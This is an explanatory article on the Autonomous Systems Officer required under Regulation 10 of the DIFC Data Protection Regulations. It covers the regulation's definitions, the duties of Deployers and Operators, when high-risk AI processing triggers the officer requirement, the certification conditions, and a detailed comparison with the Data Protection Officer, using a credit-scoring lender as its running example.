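# The Autonomous Systems Officer under Regulation 10 of the Dubai International Financial Centre

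## The DIFC and its rules on AI systems that process personal data

An Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO) is a person whom some firms in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) must appoint before they use an AI system commercially. Regulation 10 of the DIFC's Data Protection Regulations, in force since 1 September 2023, requires the appointment only if the system carries out certain high-risk processing of personal data, and it is one of four conditions on such use. The post is modelled on that of the Data Protection Officer (DPO), who independently monitors an organisation's compliance with data protection law. Most of Regulation 10 covers who is responsible for an AI system that processes personal data and what they owe to the people whose data it processes. Those rules apply at every level of risk.

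### The Centre and its Commissioner

The DIFC is a financial free zone in the emirate of Dubai, with its own civil and commercial laws, courts and data protection regulator. Federal and Dubai law established it in 2004. That year it became the first jurisdiction in the Gulf Cooperation Council (six Arab Gulf monarchies) to enact a data protection law, according to the regulator's web page, *Commissioner of Data Protection*. The current statute, the Data Protection Law, DIFC Law No. 5 of 2020 (the Law), dates from May 2020, and the DIFC amended it in July 2025.

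The DIFC needs its own privacy law because it writes its own commercial law, but it also has a business reason for one. Banks and fund managers constantly send client data across borders, and foreign regulators allow this more readily when the destination's data protection resembles their own. DIFC (2024) listed easier data transfers for local businesses among the benefits of its data protection regime. The regime closely resembles British law, and where the Commissioner has issued no guidance on a topic, DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* refer firms to guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office.

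The Commissioner of Data Protection supervises and enforces the Law. Jacques Visser holds the office, which has existed since 2007. He is also Chief Legal Officer of the DIFC Authority, the body that administers the zone and proposes its regulations. Gulf News' *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* quoted him in that role in June 2026. The same person therefore receives comments on draft rules and later enforces the resulting rules. The DIFC describes the Commissioner's office as independent of the Centre's governing bodies when it decides whether to investigate a complaint and what to recommend, even though one person holds both jobs. The office opens at least 100 inspections a year, mostly by sending firms an automated questionnaire.

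### Who answers for a System

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. A controller is the person who decides why and how to process that data. A processor handles it on a controller's behalf.

A lender in the DIFC might pay a software vendor to score loan applications with a model that the vendor developed and runs on its own servers. The lender sends the applicant's income, job and repayment history, and receives a score. In the older vocabulary, the lender is the controller and the vendor is its processor. These roles fit as long as the lender decides what the data are for, but they fit less well if the model can find new uses for the data on its own.

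DIFC Authority's *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023), the April 2023 consultation paper for what became Regulation 10, still addressed its proposals to controllers and processors. It called generative and machine-learning systems "a vastly unknown quantity" but argued that regulators already knew how to control the processing of personal data. It therefore proposed to start with the data, rather than with the content of algorithms, which other jurisdictions were trying to regulate, and asked respondents whether this was a reasonable starting point. The new definitions came in the final version, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted when the DIFC published it.

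DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023) defines a System as any machine-based system that operates autonomously or semi-autonomously, can process personal data for purposes that humans define or that it defines itself, and generates output from that processing. The guidance notes printed with the text exclude purely automated systems, which have no autonomy and whose operation humans control deterministically. A fixed scorecard that adds points for salary and deducts them for missed payments is therefore not a System, though the Law's older provisions on automated processing still cover it. It is less clear whether a statistical model that learned its weights from past loans is a System, because Regulation 10 contains no test of how much autonomy is enough.

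One of the notes extends the scope to any System that resembles the appearance or behaviour of an identifiable person, even by accident. Using such a System counts as processing that person's data, whether or not it processes any other personal data. For example, a chatbot whose voice closely resembles a branch manager's would be covered.

A Deployer is a person under whose authority, on whose direction or for whose benefit someone operates the System, or who benefits from its operation or output. Our lender is a Deployer on all these grounds, even though the vendor hosts the model and the lender did not set all of the purposes. The last ground is very wide. On a literal reading, an investor that buys the loans based on the scores is also a Deployer, because it benefits from the output.

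A Provider develops a System, or has one developed, with a view to making it available to others. An Operator is a Provider that also operates or supervises the System for a Deployer and on the Deployer's direction. The lender's vendor is both, but it would be only a Provider if it had sold the software for the lender to install and run. The enacted definition requires an Operator to run or supervise the System, but some commentaries describe the role differently. *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, from the compliance consultancy Waystone, treats any third-party vendor that supplies an AI system as the Operator, and Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) describes Operators as service providers that develop Systems on a Deployer's instructions.

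Regulation 10 deems a Deployer to be a controller and an Operator to be a processor for the System's processing, so the whole of the Law applies to them even where nobody is strictly in control. The DIFC guidance compares the System to an employee because it works under the Deployer's authority and for the Deployer's benefit, and the Deployer should answer for it as an employer answers for staff. The lender cannot defend itself by arguing that the new use for the applicants' data came from the model and not from a human.

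The Law can also apply to vendors outside the DIFC. It covers firms incorporated in the DIFC wherever they process data, and outside firms that process data in the DIFC under stable arrangements. According to the DIFC, an ongoing contract with a DIFC company can be enough, although an outside firm would not ordinarily have to notify the Commissioner or appoint a DPO. Hadef & Partners, a UAE law firm, likewise concluded after the 2025 amendments that the provision covers a wide range of businesses established elsewhere, even though the DIFC did not go as far as the EU, which also covers firms that merely target people in its territory.

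### Duties at every level of risk

Under the DIFC's permissive scheme, a firm can run a System without registering it or getting a licence from the Commissioner, but it must meet certain standards and be able to prove that it does. The Law's general principles for processing personal data bind Deployers and Operators both when a System uses the data and when it learns from them. More specific duties apply when an application or website service uses a System to process personal data.

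One is notice. On first use of the System, users must receive a clear warning of any technology in it that may process their data without human initiation, control or direction, and of how the System affects their rights under the Law. The notice also has to describe:

- the purposes that humans have defined, and the principles and limits within which the System can define more;
- the output, and what happens to it;
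- the principles behind the System's design, with any built-in safeguards;
- the codes or certifications its developers worked to, such as those of the OECD or the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Our lender would need to tell people on its application page that a model scores them, what the score is for, what the lender does with a low score, and whether the model may use their details for anything else. A misleading notice may count as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the Commissioner can investigate if someone complains.

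The evidence duties are more demanding and more technical. On request, a Deployer or Operator must show that the System complies with any audit or certification requirements in force. It must also produce evidence of the algorithms that make the System stop and seek human intervention in three situations: when processing may have an unfair or discriminatory effect on someone, when public authorities need access to personal data to prevent or prosecute crime, and when processing may breach Regulation 9, the DIFC's rules on digital marketing and online consent. Each comes with a risk and impact assessment. The System must therefore contain these algorithms, and a lender that rents its model can hardly produce evidence of them without the vendor's help. Firms may redact this material only as far as intellectual property or other legal restrictions require, and the Commissioner can demand the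 full version. Regulation 10 entitles an "affected party" to request some items and a "relevant party" to request others, but it defines neither term.

The firm must also provide a register of uses on request. It lists, among other things, what the firm uses its Systems for and why that is necessary and proportionate, how individuals can access their information, whether a System serves solely to make automated decisions, which third parties or authorities share in the processing, where they are, and what safeguards cover exports of data. The register resembles the record of processing activities that the Law already requires. The Regulations exempt an organisation with fewer than fifty staff from that record unless it engages in high-risk processing. Small firms could miss that nothing in Regulation 10 extends this exemption to the register. A lender with thirty employees and one hosted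 model should therefore expect to keep one.

The design of a System that may affect individuals, for better or worse, must also follow five concepts. The System should be ethical, meaning that its decisions and the data behind them are free of bias or that the bias has been mitigated. It should be fair, treating people equally regardless of race, gender or similar factors, and transparent, so that the firm can explain the processing in non-technical terms and support the explanation with evidence. It should also be secure, keeping personal data confidential and preventing harmful breaches, and accountable, with mechanisms such as internal governance or regular outside audits that establish who is responsible for what the System does. The first two concepts overlap heavily, and none of the five has a measurable threshold. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) traces the regulation's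 concepts to OECD guidelines and to UK and EU data protection regimes, so existing compliance with those may help a firm.

Under Regulation 10, nobody may use, operate, provide or offer a System commercially to process personal data unless its design follows the five concepts and it meets any certification requirements the Commissioner has set. This ban also covers those who are only Providers, whereas the duties on notice, evidence and the register do not. The System must also be capable of processing personal data only for purposes that humans have defined or approved, or that it has defined for itself strictly within principles and limits set by humans. The DIFC guidance describes these principles and limits as "hard coded" into the System, which cannot change them. That description fits conventional software well, but it fits less well with a language model that takes its instructions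 in ordinary prose. Neither the regulation nor the notes explain whether a written instruction or an external filter would be enough.

Most of these duties fall on "a Deployer or an Operator" without being divided between the two, so the lender and its vendor have to settle by contract who writes the notice and who holds the evidence. The DIFC expected firms to rely on contracts in this way, at least for design. In its notes, it anticipates that Deployers and Operators, as the firms the public deals with, will buy only from developers who can promise compliance in the contract. High-risk processing that triggers the officer requirement is subject to further conditions in addition to all of these duties.

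### From consultation to enforcement

The consultation ran from 18 April to 17 May 2023 (Baker McKenzie, 2023). The amended Regulations took effect on 1 September, but the DIFC did not announce them until 7 September. Regulation 10 contains no transitional period, so on its face it bound firms before most of them could have read it.

Enforcement came much later, and its starting date is less certain. Waystone reported that the DIFC planned to begin enforcing Regulation 10 "early in 2026". The website Noqta instead gives 1 January 2026 as a deadline for compliance and describes enforcement as live. Both are secondary accounts, and a regulator's plan to start enforcing is not a statutory deadline. January 2026 is a fair working date for the start of enforcement, but the only date that matters in the regulation itself is September 2023, so a firm that ignored its duties in 2024 was in breach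 even if nobody was checking compliance.

The DIFC used part of the interval to develop ways to certify and check Systems. On enactment, in a statement carried by Al Bawaba's *DIFC Enacts Amended Data Protection Regulations*, it spoke of testing use cases through inspection, supervision and possibly a sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms can try out a System. The Commissioner published a certification framework in September 2024, according to Waystone's *September 2024 WCS Middle East RegulatUpdate* (2024), and the DIFC later soft-launched an "accelerator" in which firms can check their Systems against Regulation 10. The share of DIFC firms using AI rose from 33% in 2024 to 52%, according to the news agency ANI's *DFSA Advances Competitiveness with AI and New Regulations* (2026).

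In June 2026 the DIFC Authority proposed changes to Regulation 10 and a new Regulation 11 on accreditation and certification, with comments due by 18 July, as Hadef & Partners noted. The definitions and duties of September 2023 remain in force.

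## When a firm must appoint an officer

Regulation 10.3.3 bans certain commercial uses of AI unless four conditions are all met, one of which is that the firm has appointed an officer. A lender using a scoring model covered by the ban is therefore in breach if the model is uncertified or the lender has no officer. A firm needs no officer if none of its Systems are covered by the ban, however many it has.

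The ban applies only when someone uses, operates, provides or offers a System for commercial use in order to carry out certain high-risk processing. Some summaries omit one of these two elements, partly because of the drafting. Mayer Brown, for example, describes a ban on using a System for high-risk processing and doesn't mention commercial use. In the provision, "for commercial use" follows a list of verbs ending in "otherwise make available", and grammatically it could apply to that last verb alone. A firm could then not use a System for high-risk processing even for a non-commercial purpose. The word "otherwise" counts against this reading because it implies that the earlier verbs are also examples of making a System available. Clyde & Co also read the whole provision as a ban on commercial use.

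The ban in Regulation 10.3.3 is narrower in one respect than Regulation 10.3.2, which covers Systems at every level of risk. Regulation 10.3.2 also forbids people to receive the benefit or output of a non-compliant System, but Regulation 10.3.3 omits these words. An investor that buys loans because of a model's scores may count as a Deployer, but it probably does not need an officer because it does not use the model in the ordinary sense of "use".

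### Which processing is high-risk

The definition comes from the Law and not from Regulation 10. Under DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (2022), processing is a High Risk Processing Activity if at least one of these descriptions fits it:

- (a) It includes the adoption of new or different technologies or methods, and this materially increases the risk to a person's security or rights or makes it harder for the person to exercise those rights.
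- (b) It involves a considerable amount of personal data, including data on staff and contractors, and is likely to result in a high risk to the people concerned, for example because the data are sensitive or poorly secured.
- (c) It involves a systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, and decisions based on this evaluation have legal or similarly significant effects on them.
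- (d) It involves a material amount of special categories of personal data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinions or criminal record, or biometric data that identify someone.

Two reviews of the July 2025 amendments to the Law, DLA Piper's *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025) and one by Hadef & Partners, list no change to this definition.

Regulation 10.3.3 refers only to sub-clause (a) of the definition of High Risk Processing Activities, which covers new technology. Read literally, it does not require an officer just because a firm processes large volumes of data, uses automated evaluation or handles sensitive data. *DIFC Regulation 10* (Malik, 2026), a guide from the compliance software company Vanta, treats all four sub-clauses as triggers. The notes that the DIFC printed with the Regulations give this view some support, since they describe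 the certification conditions as applying to "any High Risk Processing Activities". The literal reading is still stronger, because guidance is non-binding under the Law and the drafters would have had no reason to cite sub-clause (a) alone if they had meant the whole definition.

The choice between these readings affects fewer firms because the sub-clauses overlap. A lender's scoring model, for example, fits (c) because it evaluates people automatically and affects whether they get a loan. It will often fit (a) as well, because it is a new method that raises the risk to applicants. The choice matters when the processing was already high-risk and the System adds little risk. If an insurer installs a System to route scanned medical claims to the right department, (d) applies because the System processes a material amount of health data. But if the routing is no riskier than the old mailroom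 was, (a) does not apply, and under the narrower reading the insurer needs no ASO. It still has the Law's other duties for high-risk processing, such as a data protection impact assessment.

Sub-clause (a) requires that the processing include new or different technology and that the change have a consequence for people. Clifford Chance (2020) gave AI and machine learning as examples of such technology when the Law was new, and most Systems will meet the first requirement. However, the Law does not specify how long a technology stays new, or whether it must be new to the market or only to the firm. The word "different" suggests a comparison with the firm's earlier method. A lender that replaces its loan officers with a model ten years after its competitors did so has still adopted a different method. A lender that has used the same model since 2015 is harder to classify, though it would be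 odd if a risky System fell outside the ban only because it was old.

The consequence is usually harder to judge, because "materially" has no definition or threshold. If nobody at the lender can explain a model's refusals, unfair refusals are more likely and harder for applicants to contest. Sub-clause (a) can also apply to a System that makes no decisions about anyone. For example, a vendor that trains a language model on clients' letters may be unable to remove one client's data on request. Mayer Brown mentions erasure as a right that a System's technology can limit. For applications and websites that use Systems, Regulation 10 already requires an assessment of the risk that processing will become high-risk. A firm that concludes that (a) does not apply should record its reasons in that assessment.

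### What counts as commercial use

Regulation 10 does not define "commercial use", and under the Regulations an expression without capital letters has its natural meaning. The term could cover only the use of a System in what the firm sells or in how it deals with customers, or it could cover any use in the course of business.

The broad reading is better supported. The Law exempts personal and household activity with no connection to a commercial purpose, which suggests a contrast between commercial and private life rather than between a firm's customers and its staff. That exemption uses a slightly different phrase and serves a different function, so it does not settle the question. Regulation 10.3.2 provides a better argument, because "for commercial use" also limits its ban on Systems that set their own purposes without human limits. On the narrow reading, a firm could run such a System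 on its own employees without breaching that provision, and it is hard to believe the DIFC intended this.

The choice of reading makes no difference for credit scoring, because lending is the lender's business and the score helps decide who gets a loan. A new model that influences access to money will also tend to meet sub-clause (a), so a lender should assume it needs an officer unless it can show that the model adds no material risk.

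The hardest common case is a firm that screens CVs for its own vacancies. It sells nothing to the applicants, and on the narrow reading hiring is internal administration. But Malik lists automated hiring decisions and employee monitoring among high-risk commercial activities, along with credit scoring. If the firm rents the screening tool, there is much less doubt, because the vendor is certainly making the System available commercially and the ban applies to the vendor too. The phrase is decisive only when the firm built the tool itself and uses it on its own applicants. Such a tool can reject people for discriminatory reasons as easily as a rented one, so the cautious course is to appoint an officer.

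A customer chatbot is plainly in commercial use, so whether the firm must appoint an officer depends on the risk. A chatbot that gives out branch opening hours and keeps no record of who asked is unlikely to meet sub-clause (a). The risk to customers may rise materially if the same chatbot can read account histories and steer customers towards products, or if it selects which complaints reach a human. The firm therefore has to reassess the chatbot when it gives it new tasks or access to new data, even if the underlying model stays the same.

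A meeting note-taker raises less concern on both counts. Firms mostly use one internally, though in client meetings it becomes part of the service. A transcript that the participants know about and can correct adds little risk. If the tool recognises speakers by voice, it uses biometric data, which points to sub-clause (d) and so does not trigger the ban by itself. The tool raises more concern if the vendor keeps the recordings to train its models, or if managers use the summaries to rate staff. Most firms with an ordinary note-taker will not need an officer for it.

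### Credit scoring under the four conditions

The lender's model may go into commercial use only if:

- the Commissioner has established audit and certification requirements for Systems in high-risk processing;
- the model complies with all of them;
- it processes personal data solely for purposes that humans have defined or approved;
- the Deployer or Operator has appointed an ASO.

All of the conditions must be met, because the enacted text joins them with "and". Mayer Brown's January 2026 summary joins them with "or" and omits the condition that the System must comply with the certification requirements. That reading cannot be right, because if one condition were enough, the ban would have ended for everyone on the day the Commissioner set those requirements, whether or not any System met them.

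The Commissioner issues the requirements, and the DIFC's notes state the intention that nobody should use a System for high-risk processing until that has happened. The Global Privacy Assembly (2024), an international forum of privacy regulators, reported that an expert committee was still working on the certification process in July 2024. The lender therefore could not lawfully have used its model commercially from September 2023 until at least September 2024, even with an officer in post.

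According to Waystone's *Regulatory Compliance Updates September 2024* (2024), the Commissioner's Accreditation and Certification Framework of September 2024 has one part on how an organisation becomes an accredited certification body and another on how such a body certifies a System for high-risk processing. In 2026, Mayer Brown still expected further guidance on the requirements. Both accounts may be right, because in 2023 the DIFC anticipated general requirements for all Systems and additional or different ones for high-risk Systems. The framework covers high-risk Systems, the only ones relevant to Regulation 10.3.3, and the general requirements may be what is still missing. An approved certifier was also working before Mayer Brown wrote, which suggests that there were already requirements to certify against. The lender should treat this condition as met since September 2024, but expect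 that further guidance could add to what its model has to satisfy. It also cannot treat the framework as non-binding guidance, because Regulation 10.3.3 makes compliance with the Commissioner's requirements a condition of lawful use.

An accredited certification body then has to certify the model. The certificate applies to the System, not the firm, so a lender that adds a second high-risk model needs a second certificate. Malik points out that a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is not a substitute, because it covers the organisation's management system and not the individual model. The lender's own organisation still matters, because Waystone lists an internal governance framework for AI among the certification requirements. It is less clear whether one certificate for the vendor's hosted model would cover every lender that uses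 it. Each lender may supply different data and choose a different cut-off for refusing loans, either of which could make the results less fair, so the lender should ask which configuration the certificate covers.

Few bodies can issue a certificate. In November 2025, weeks before enforcement was due to start, Pinsent Masons' *A closer look at Regulation 10 (including certification requirements)* (2025) described White Label Consultancy as the only external body with DIFC approval. Malik named another accredited body, Middle East Privacy, in September 2026, which makes at least two if White Label Consultancy has kept its approval. Malik's guide also promotes Vanta's partnership with Middle East Privacy, so a firm should confirm the accreditation with the Commissioner's office before paying for a certificate. Middle East Privacy also supplies outsourced officers. GCC LexAI's *DIFC Regulation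 10*, a machine-generated summary of the framework, lists independence among the criteria for certification bodies, and it is hard to see how a body could independently certify a System while supplying the officer who oversees it.

The condition on purposes is stricter than the rule for ordinary Systems, because in high-risk processing a human must define or approve each purpose and not just the limits on purposes. Suppose the lender uses the model to estimate the probability of default. Finding new patterns in repayment histories does not breach this condition, because it changes the method and not the purpose. However, someone at the lender must give approval before the model uses the same data to predict which applicants would buy insurance. The condition is harder to apply to an AI agent that receives a broad instruction and chooses its own intermediate tasks, because Regulation 10 does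 not distinguish a purpose from a step towards one.

The last condition is that the Deployer or Operator "has appointed" an officer, so the appointment has to come before commercial use. Malik advises firms to appoint the officer before certification begins, which is sensible because the officer can then help prepare the evidence that the certifier will ask for.

### Whether one appointment is enough

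Regulation 10.3.3 requires "the Deployer or Operator", here the lender or its vendor, to have appointed an officer. Clyde & Co wrote that compliance may require an appointment "by either deployers or operators", but Malik's guide tells both Deployers and Operators to appoint one.

The literal wording favours a single appointment. Every Operator works for a Deployer, so if the DIFC had wanted an officer at the Deployer in every case, it could have left Operators out of the condition. Including them makes sense if the Operator's appointment can count instead. But "or" may only mean that each firm must appoint an officer when it uses or operates the System. The purpose of the post somewhat supports this reading, because an officer at the vendor can examine how the model works but may never see what the lender does with a low score, while an officer at the lender may know little about how the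 vendor trained the model.

One appointment probably satisfies the text, but it leaves each firm dependent on the other. If the lender relies on the vendor's officer and that person resigns without a successor, the lender's own use of the model may immediately become unlawful. The contract should name the firm that appoints the officer, give the officer access to both firms' records, and require notice of any vacancy. A vendor that serves twenty lenders could perhaps rely on its own officer for all of them, but it could hardly rely on an officer at one lender, who would have no access to the other nineteen lenders' applicants or decisions. A lender that built its model, or bought it from a Provider that does not run it, has no Operator and must appoint an officer itself.

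Appointing two officers is safer for high-value or sensitive decisions, at least until the Commissioner clarifies the wording. The June 2026 proposals would not change how responsibility is divided between Deployers and Operators, according to Hadef & Partners.

### What a Provider may offer before its customer appoints

The ban also covers anyone who provides or offers a System for commercial use in high-risk processing. A vendor that sells scoring software without running it is only a Provider, and an appointment counts only if a Deployer or Operator makes it. Before the first sale, there is no Deployer. Read literally, Regulation 10.3.3 would therefore forbid the vendor to offer its software to lenders until one of them had appointed an officer for a product it had not yet bought.

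The DIFC's notes do not address this, but the DIFC probably did not intend to prevent vendors from marketing. On a more workable reading, the vendor may negotiate and demonstrate the software but may not make it available for live scoring until all four conditions hold. In the meantime, the vendor can apply for certification, as the framework's summary suggests that the framework covers Providers. It can also demonstrate the model on invented applicants, which avoids processing anyone's personal data, although on a strict reading the vendor is still offering the System.

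Some Providers may be outside the ban. The Regulations apply only to persons covered by the Law, which applies to controllers and processors of personal data. A vendor that sells software and never handles personal data could argue that it is neither. That argument fails if a DIFC vendor trained the model on real borrowers' records, because the vendor was then processing personal data itself.

The purpose of the offer also matters. A general-purpose language model is not offered specifically for high-risk processing, and its Provider may not know that a customer plans to score loans with it. A vendor that advertises the same model as a credit-scoring tool cannot use this defence. It should deliver the model only after the lender confirms in writing that it has an officer in post and that the certificate covers the version it will use.

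## What the officer does, compared with a Data Protection Officer

Regulation 10 describes the Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO) in one clause and does not list the officer's duties. The clause, reproduced in the online archive AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023), gives the officer "the same or substantially similar competencies, status, role and task of a DPO" under Articles 17 and 18 of the Law. The DIFC wrote those articles in 2020 for someone who oversees how a whole organisation handles personal data, so a firm that appoints an ASO has to work out for itself how they apply to someone who oversees an AI system.

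### The DPO's position and tasks

Article 17 of the Law, in the March 2022 text published by the DIFC, requires a DPO to know the Law and be able to perform the tasks in Article 18. The DPO works independently, acts on his or her own authority and reports directly to senior management. The DPO must also have sufficient resources and timely, unrestricted access to information within the firm. Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* (2025), which reviews the July 2025 amendments, lists no change to these rules.

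The DPO must also notify the Commissioner of all relevant information within the organisation, unless it is legally privileged or another law forbids its disclosure. The duty is narrower under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a DPO to cooperate with the regulator and act as its contact point. But the GDPR also forbids a firm to dismiss or penalise a DPO for doing the job, while Articles 17 and 18 of the DIFC law contain no such ban.

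Under Article 18, a DPO must at least:

- monitor compliance with the Law, other DIFC privacy rules and the firm's own data protection policies, including staff training and audits;
- inform and advise the firm and its staff about their obligations, including under foreign data protection laws that apply to the firm;
- advise on data protection impact assessments when asked;
- cooperate with the Commissioner and act as the contact point on processing;
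- receive and act on the Commissioner's findings, directives and sanctions.

The firm must involve the DPO in good time in every issue about personal data protection. It must make sure that any other work by the DPO creates no conflict of interest. People whose data the firm processes may contact the DPO about that processing and their rights.

### The same tasks applied to a System

A DPO's work already includes Systems, because the DPO monitors compliance with the Law, which is defined to include the Regulations made under it, and so Regulation 10. If the ASO's tasks were identical, a lender with both officers would have two people doing the same job. The words "substantially similar" allow a more sensible reading, in which the ASO performs the same kinds of task for a particular System, in enough depth to judge how it behaves.

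Monitoring differs most between the two roles. A DPO who reviews a loan department can check its policies, access rights and records, which stay the same until someone changes them. A scoring model may behave differently after the vendor retrains it or when the mix of loan applicants changes, even if all the staff follow the policy. The lender's ASO would need to check whether the model still uses data only for approved purposes, whether it still triggers human intervention when it should, and whether the certificate covers the version now running.

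To do this, the officer could keep a set of invented applications that should trigger human review and run them through the system after every update. The officer could also compare refusal rates between groups of applicants. Article 11 of the Law allows a firm to process sensitive data if this is proportionate and necessary to protect someone from potential bias, so the comparison could include ethnic origin if the lender holds that information.

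The ASO also has to give advice earlier than is often the case in ordinary data protection work. If the lender rents its model, it has the most influence over the vendor before it signs the contract, so the ASO should help decide what evidence the vendor must supply and how much notice it must give of a new version. Later, the credit team might ask whether it can add applicants' phone location data to the model. The ASO would need to know whether anyone has approved that use and whether location could act as a proxy for ethnic origin.

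Before the lender starts high-risk processing, it must assess the impact. The assessment covers the processing and its purposes, whether it is necessary and proportionate, its lawful basis, and the risks and safeguards. An ASO can ask whether the model needs every input, how often it wrongly refuses good borrowers, and whether a human reviewer would notice these mistakes. The vendor must provide the information the lender reasonably requests for the assessment. The lender must also check that the processing still matches the assessment, both from time to time and whenever the risk changes, as it can when a model is retrained.

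If the assessment shows that risks remain particularly high despite the safeguards, the lender must consult the Commissioner, who aims to reply within four weeks but can take up to eight in complex cases. The ASO is well placed to notice when a consultation is due, but the lender is responsible for it.

Article 17 requires reports to senior management but does not set their frequency or content. For a credit model, a useful report would include complaints, cases where staff overrode the score, changes by the vendor and unresolved problems. According to *DIFC Regulation 10: The AI Architecture It Demands* (2026), a post by the AI architect Ercin Dedeoglu, final accountability stays with the board. Regulation 10 does not mention boards, but it treats the Deployer as a controller, and appointing an officer does not transfer the firm's liability to that person.

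If a firm has both officers, Article 18 would make each of them a contact point for the Commissioner, which could cause confusion. When the Commissioner asks for unredacted evidence of the algorithms that trigger human intervention, the ASO should know the answer, but the DPO may know what the firm has already told the Commissioner. The firm should decide in advance who replies and make sure both officers see the correspondence.

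### When a firm needs only one of the officers

Under Article 16 of the Law, a controller or processor must appoint a DPO if it performs High Risk Processing Activities "on a systematic or regular basis". For this purpose, processing that falls under any of the four sub-clauses of the definition qualifies. DIFC bodies, such as the DIFC Authority, must have a DPO whatever the risk, except for the courts when they act judicially. The Commissioner can also require other firms to designate one, and any firm may do so voluntarily.

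The table compares the two posts under the enacted text.

| | DPO | ASO |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Systematic or regular high-risk processing of any kind, status as a DIFC body, or a requirement from the Commissioner | Commercial use of a System for high-risk processing under sub-clause (a), however rarely |
| Who appoints | The controller or processor | The Deployer or Operator |
| Knowledge required | The Law and its requirements, with the ability to perform the tasks | The same or substantially similar, with no express technical requirement |
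| Independence | Acts independently and on his or her own authority, with enough resources and full access to information | The same or substantially similar |
| Tasks | Monitoring, advice, oversight of impact assessments, contact with the Commissioner, and in some firms an annual assessment | Monitoring, advice (including on impact assessments) and contact with the Commissioner, but no annual assessment |
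| Reporting | Directly to senior management, with a duty to notify the Commissioner of relevant information | The same or substantially similar |

A firm whose staff check job candidates' criminal records by hand needs a DPO because it regularly processes a material amount of criminal records, which are a special category of personal data. Regulation 10 does not apply because the firm does not use a System, so it does not need an ASO.

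An ASO can also be required where a DPO is not, though this should be rare. Suppose a consultancy that does no other high-risk processing runs a new model once, on a client's staff records, to recommend whom the client should make redundant. Because the model materially increases the risk to those employees and the use is commercial, the consultancy or its client must have appointed an ASO. Regulation 10.3.3 has no exception for occasional use. The consultancy probably does not need a DPO for one project, since it does not do such work regularly. The Commissioner could still argue that running every employee through the same model is "systematic", a term the Law does not define.

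A vendor outside the DIFC may be a second example. Such vendors ordinarily need no DPO, but Regulation 10 contains no similar exception for the ASO. A foreign vendor that runs a scoring model and supplies the officer the lender relies on may therefore have an ASO without needing a DPO.

These are exceptions. Sub-clause (a) is also part of the test for whether a DPO is required, so a lender that scores applicants every day must have a DPO and also meet the ASO requirement.

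### What the cross-reference omits

The Law's definition of a DPO refers to Articles 16 to 19, but Regulation 10 refers only to Articles 17 and 18. This suggests that the drafters left out Articles 16 and 19 deliberately, although they did not explain why.

Several practical rules in Article 16 do not expressly apply to the ASO. Under them, a DPO must live in the UAE unless they work for the firm's corporate group and do a similar job for it internationally. The firm must also publish the DPO's contact details and, if the Commissioner asks, confirm the DPO's identity in writing. The lack of an express publication rule for the ASO is awkward because Article 18 allows people to contact the DPO. If that right extends to the ASO, a refused loan applicant may contact an officer whose details the lender has no express duty to publish. The lender can easily solve this by adding the officer's details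 to the notice about the model.

Article 19 requires a DPO whose appointment was mandatory to assess the controller's processing at least once a year. The firm submits the assessment to the Commissioner and indicates whether it plans any high-risk processing in the following year. Firms that fail to complete the assessment have been liable to a fine of up to $25,000 since July 2025, according to Baker McKenzie. The ASO has no equivalent task. This makes little difference to the lender, whose DPO must cover the scoring model along with the rest of its processing. But the consultancy with an ASO and no DPO has no annual assessment to file, so the Commissioner may never learn of its model unless someone complains or asks.

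The cross-reference also omits the part of Article 20 that makes a DPO responsible for overseeing impact assessments. Article 18 requires advice only "where requested". On a literal reading, the lender could complete the assessment of its model without asking the ASO for advice, if it had involved the officer in good time. That would defeat much of the purpose of the post, so the lender's procedures should require the ASO's written opinion.

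The most serious omission is that the officer has no express power to stop a System. Article 17 lets the officer act on his or her own authority only in performing the officer's duties, so the officer can open an inquiry without permission but is not in charge of lending. This limit makes some sense, because an officer who decided each day whether the model should run would soon be monitoring his or her own decisions. But a faulty model can refuse hundreds of people before management next meets to consider the officer's report.

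Dedeoglu contrasts Regulation 10 with guidance that the UAE central bank issued in February 2026, which expects the institutions the bank licenses to be able to stop using an AI model immediately at any time. The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), not the central bank, normally regulates financial firms in the DIFC, so the guidance is a useful model for them rather than a rule. Even this guidance, as Dedeoglu describes it, places the requirement on the institution and not on a particular officer.

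The ASO does have an indirect way to get the processing stopped. If Article 17 applies in full, the officer must tell the Commissioner about a serious fault in the model, and the Commissioner can direct the lender to stop. A confidentiality clause in the vendor's contract would probably not excuse the officer from reporting, since the exception covers duties of non-disclosure under "Applicable Law", which the Law defines as laws, regulations, court orders and the like. But going to the regulator is slow and likely to damage the officer's relations with management. A firm would do better to give the ASO a limited power in the appointment letter, for example to send all applications to human staff for 48 hours while senior management decides what to do.

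### Attempts to write a job description

The post was created with little public explanation. The DIFC Authority's April 2023 consultation paper listed DPOs first among the people invited to comment, but it did not mention a new officer. It proposed basing further regulation on guidance with use cases and case studies. By September, the enacted text included the post, defined only by the reference to Articles 17 and 18.

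Nine months later, the regulator was still planning to define the job. The DIFC's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2024 Entry Form* (2024), which entered Regulation 10 for an international privacy award in June 2024, said that an advisory committee would help develop the officer's obligations and "job description". The committee included members of other privacy authorities and of bodies such as the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The form used two names for the officer, "Autonomous" in one place and "Automated" in another. An award entry is promotional and has no legal force, but this one is good evidence that the DIFC did not regard the cross-reference as a complete definition.

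Before enforcement began, Waystone reported that the DIFC had recently launched a survey on the expected role of the ASO and that further guidance was likely to follow. Waystone also described the officer's competencies and tasks as those "advised by the DIFC Commissioner", anticipating guidance that had not yet appeared. Neither the survey results nor any official guidance on the officer's duties appears to be public. The DIFC's FAQs explain when a firm needs a DPO and how to file the annual assessment, but they have no entry on the ASO.

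When enforcement began, firms therefore still had only the single clause that the DIFC enacted in 2023. Until there is guidance, a firm can write its officer's job description from Articles 17 and 18 and record how it adapted each task to its System. This gives it a reasonable answer if the Commissioner asks what its officer does.

### The June 2026 proposals

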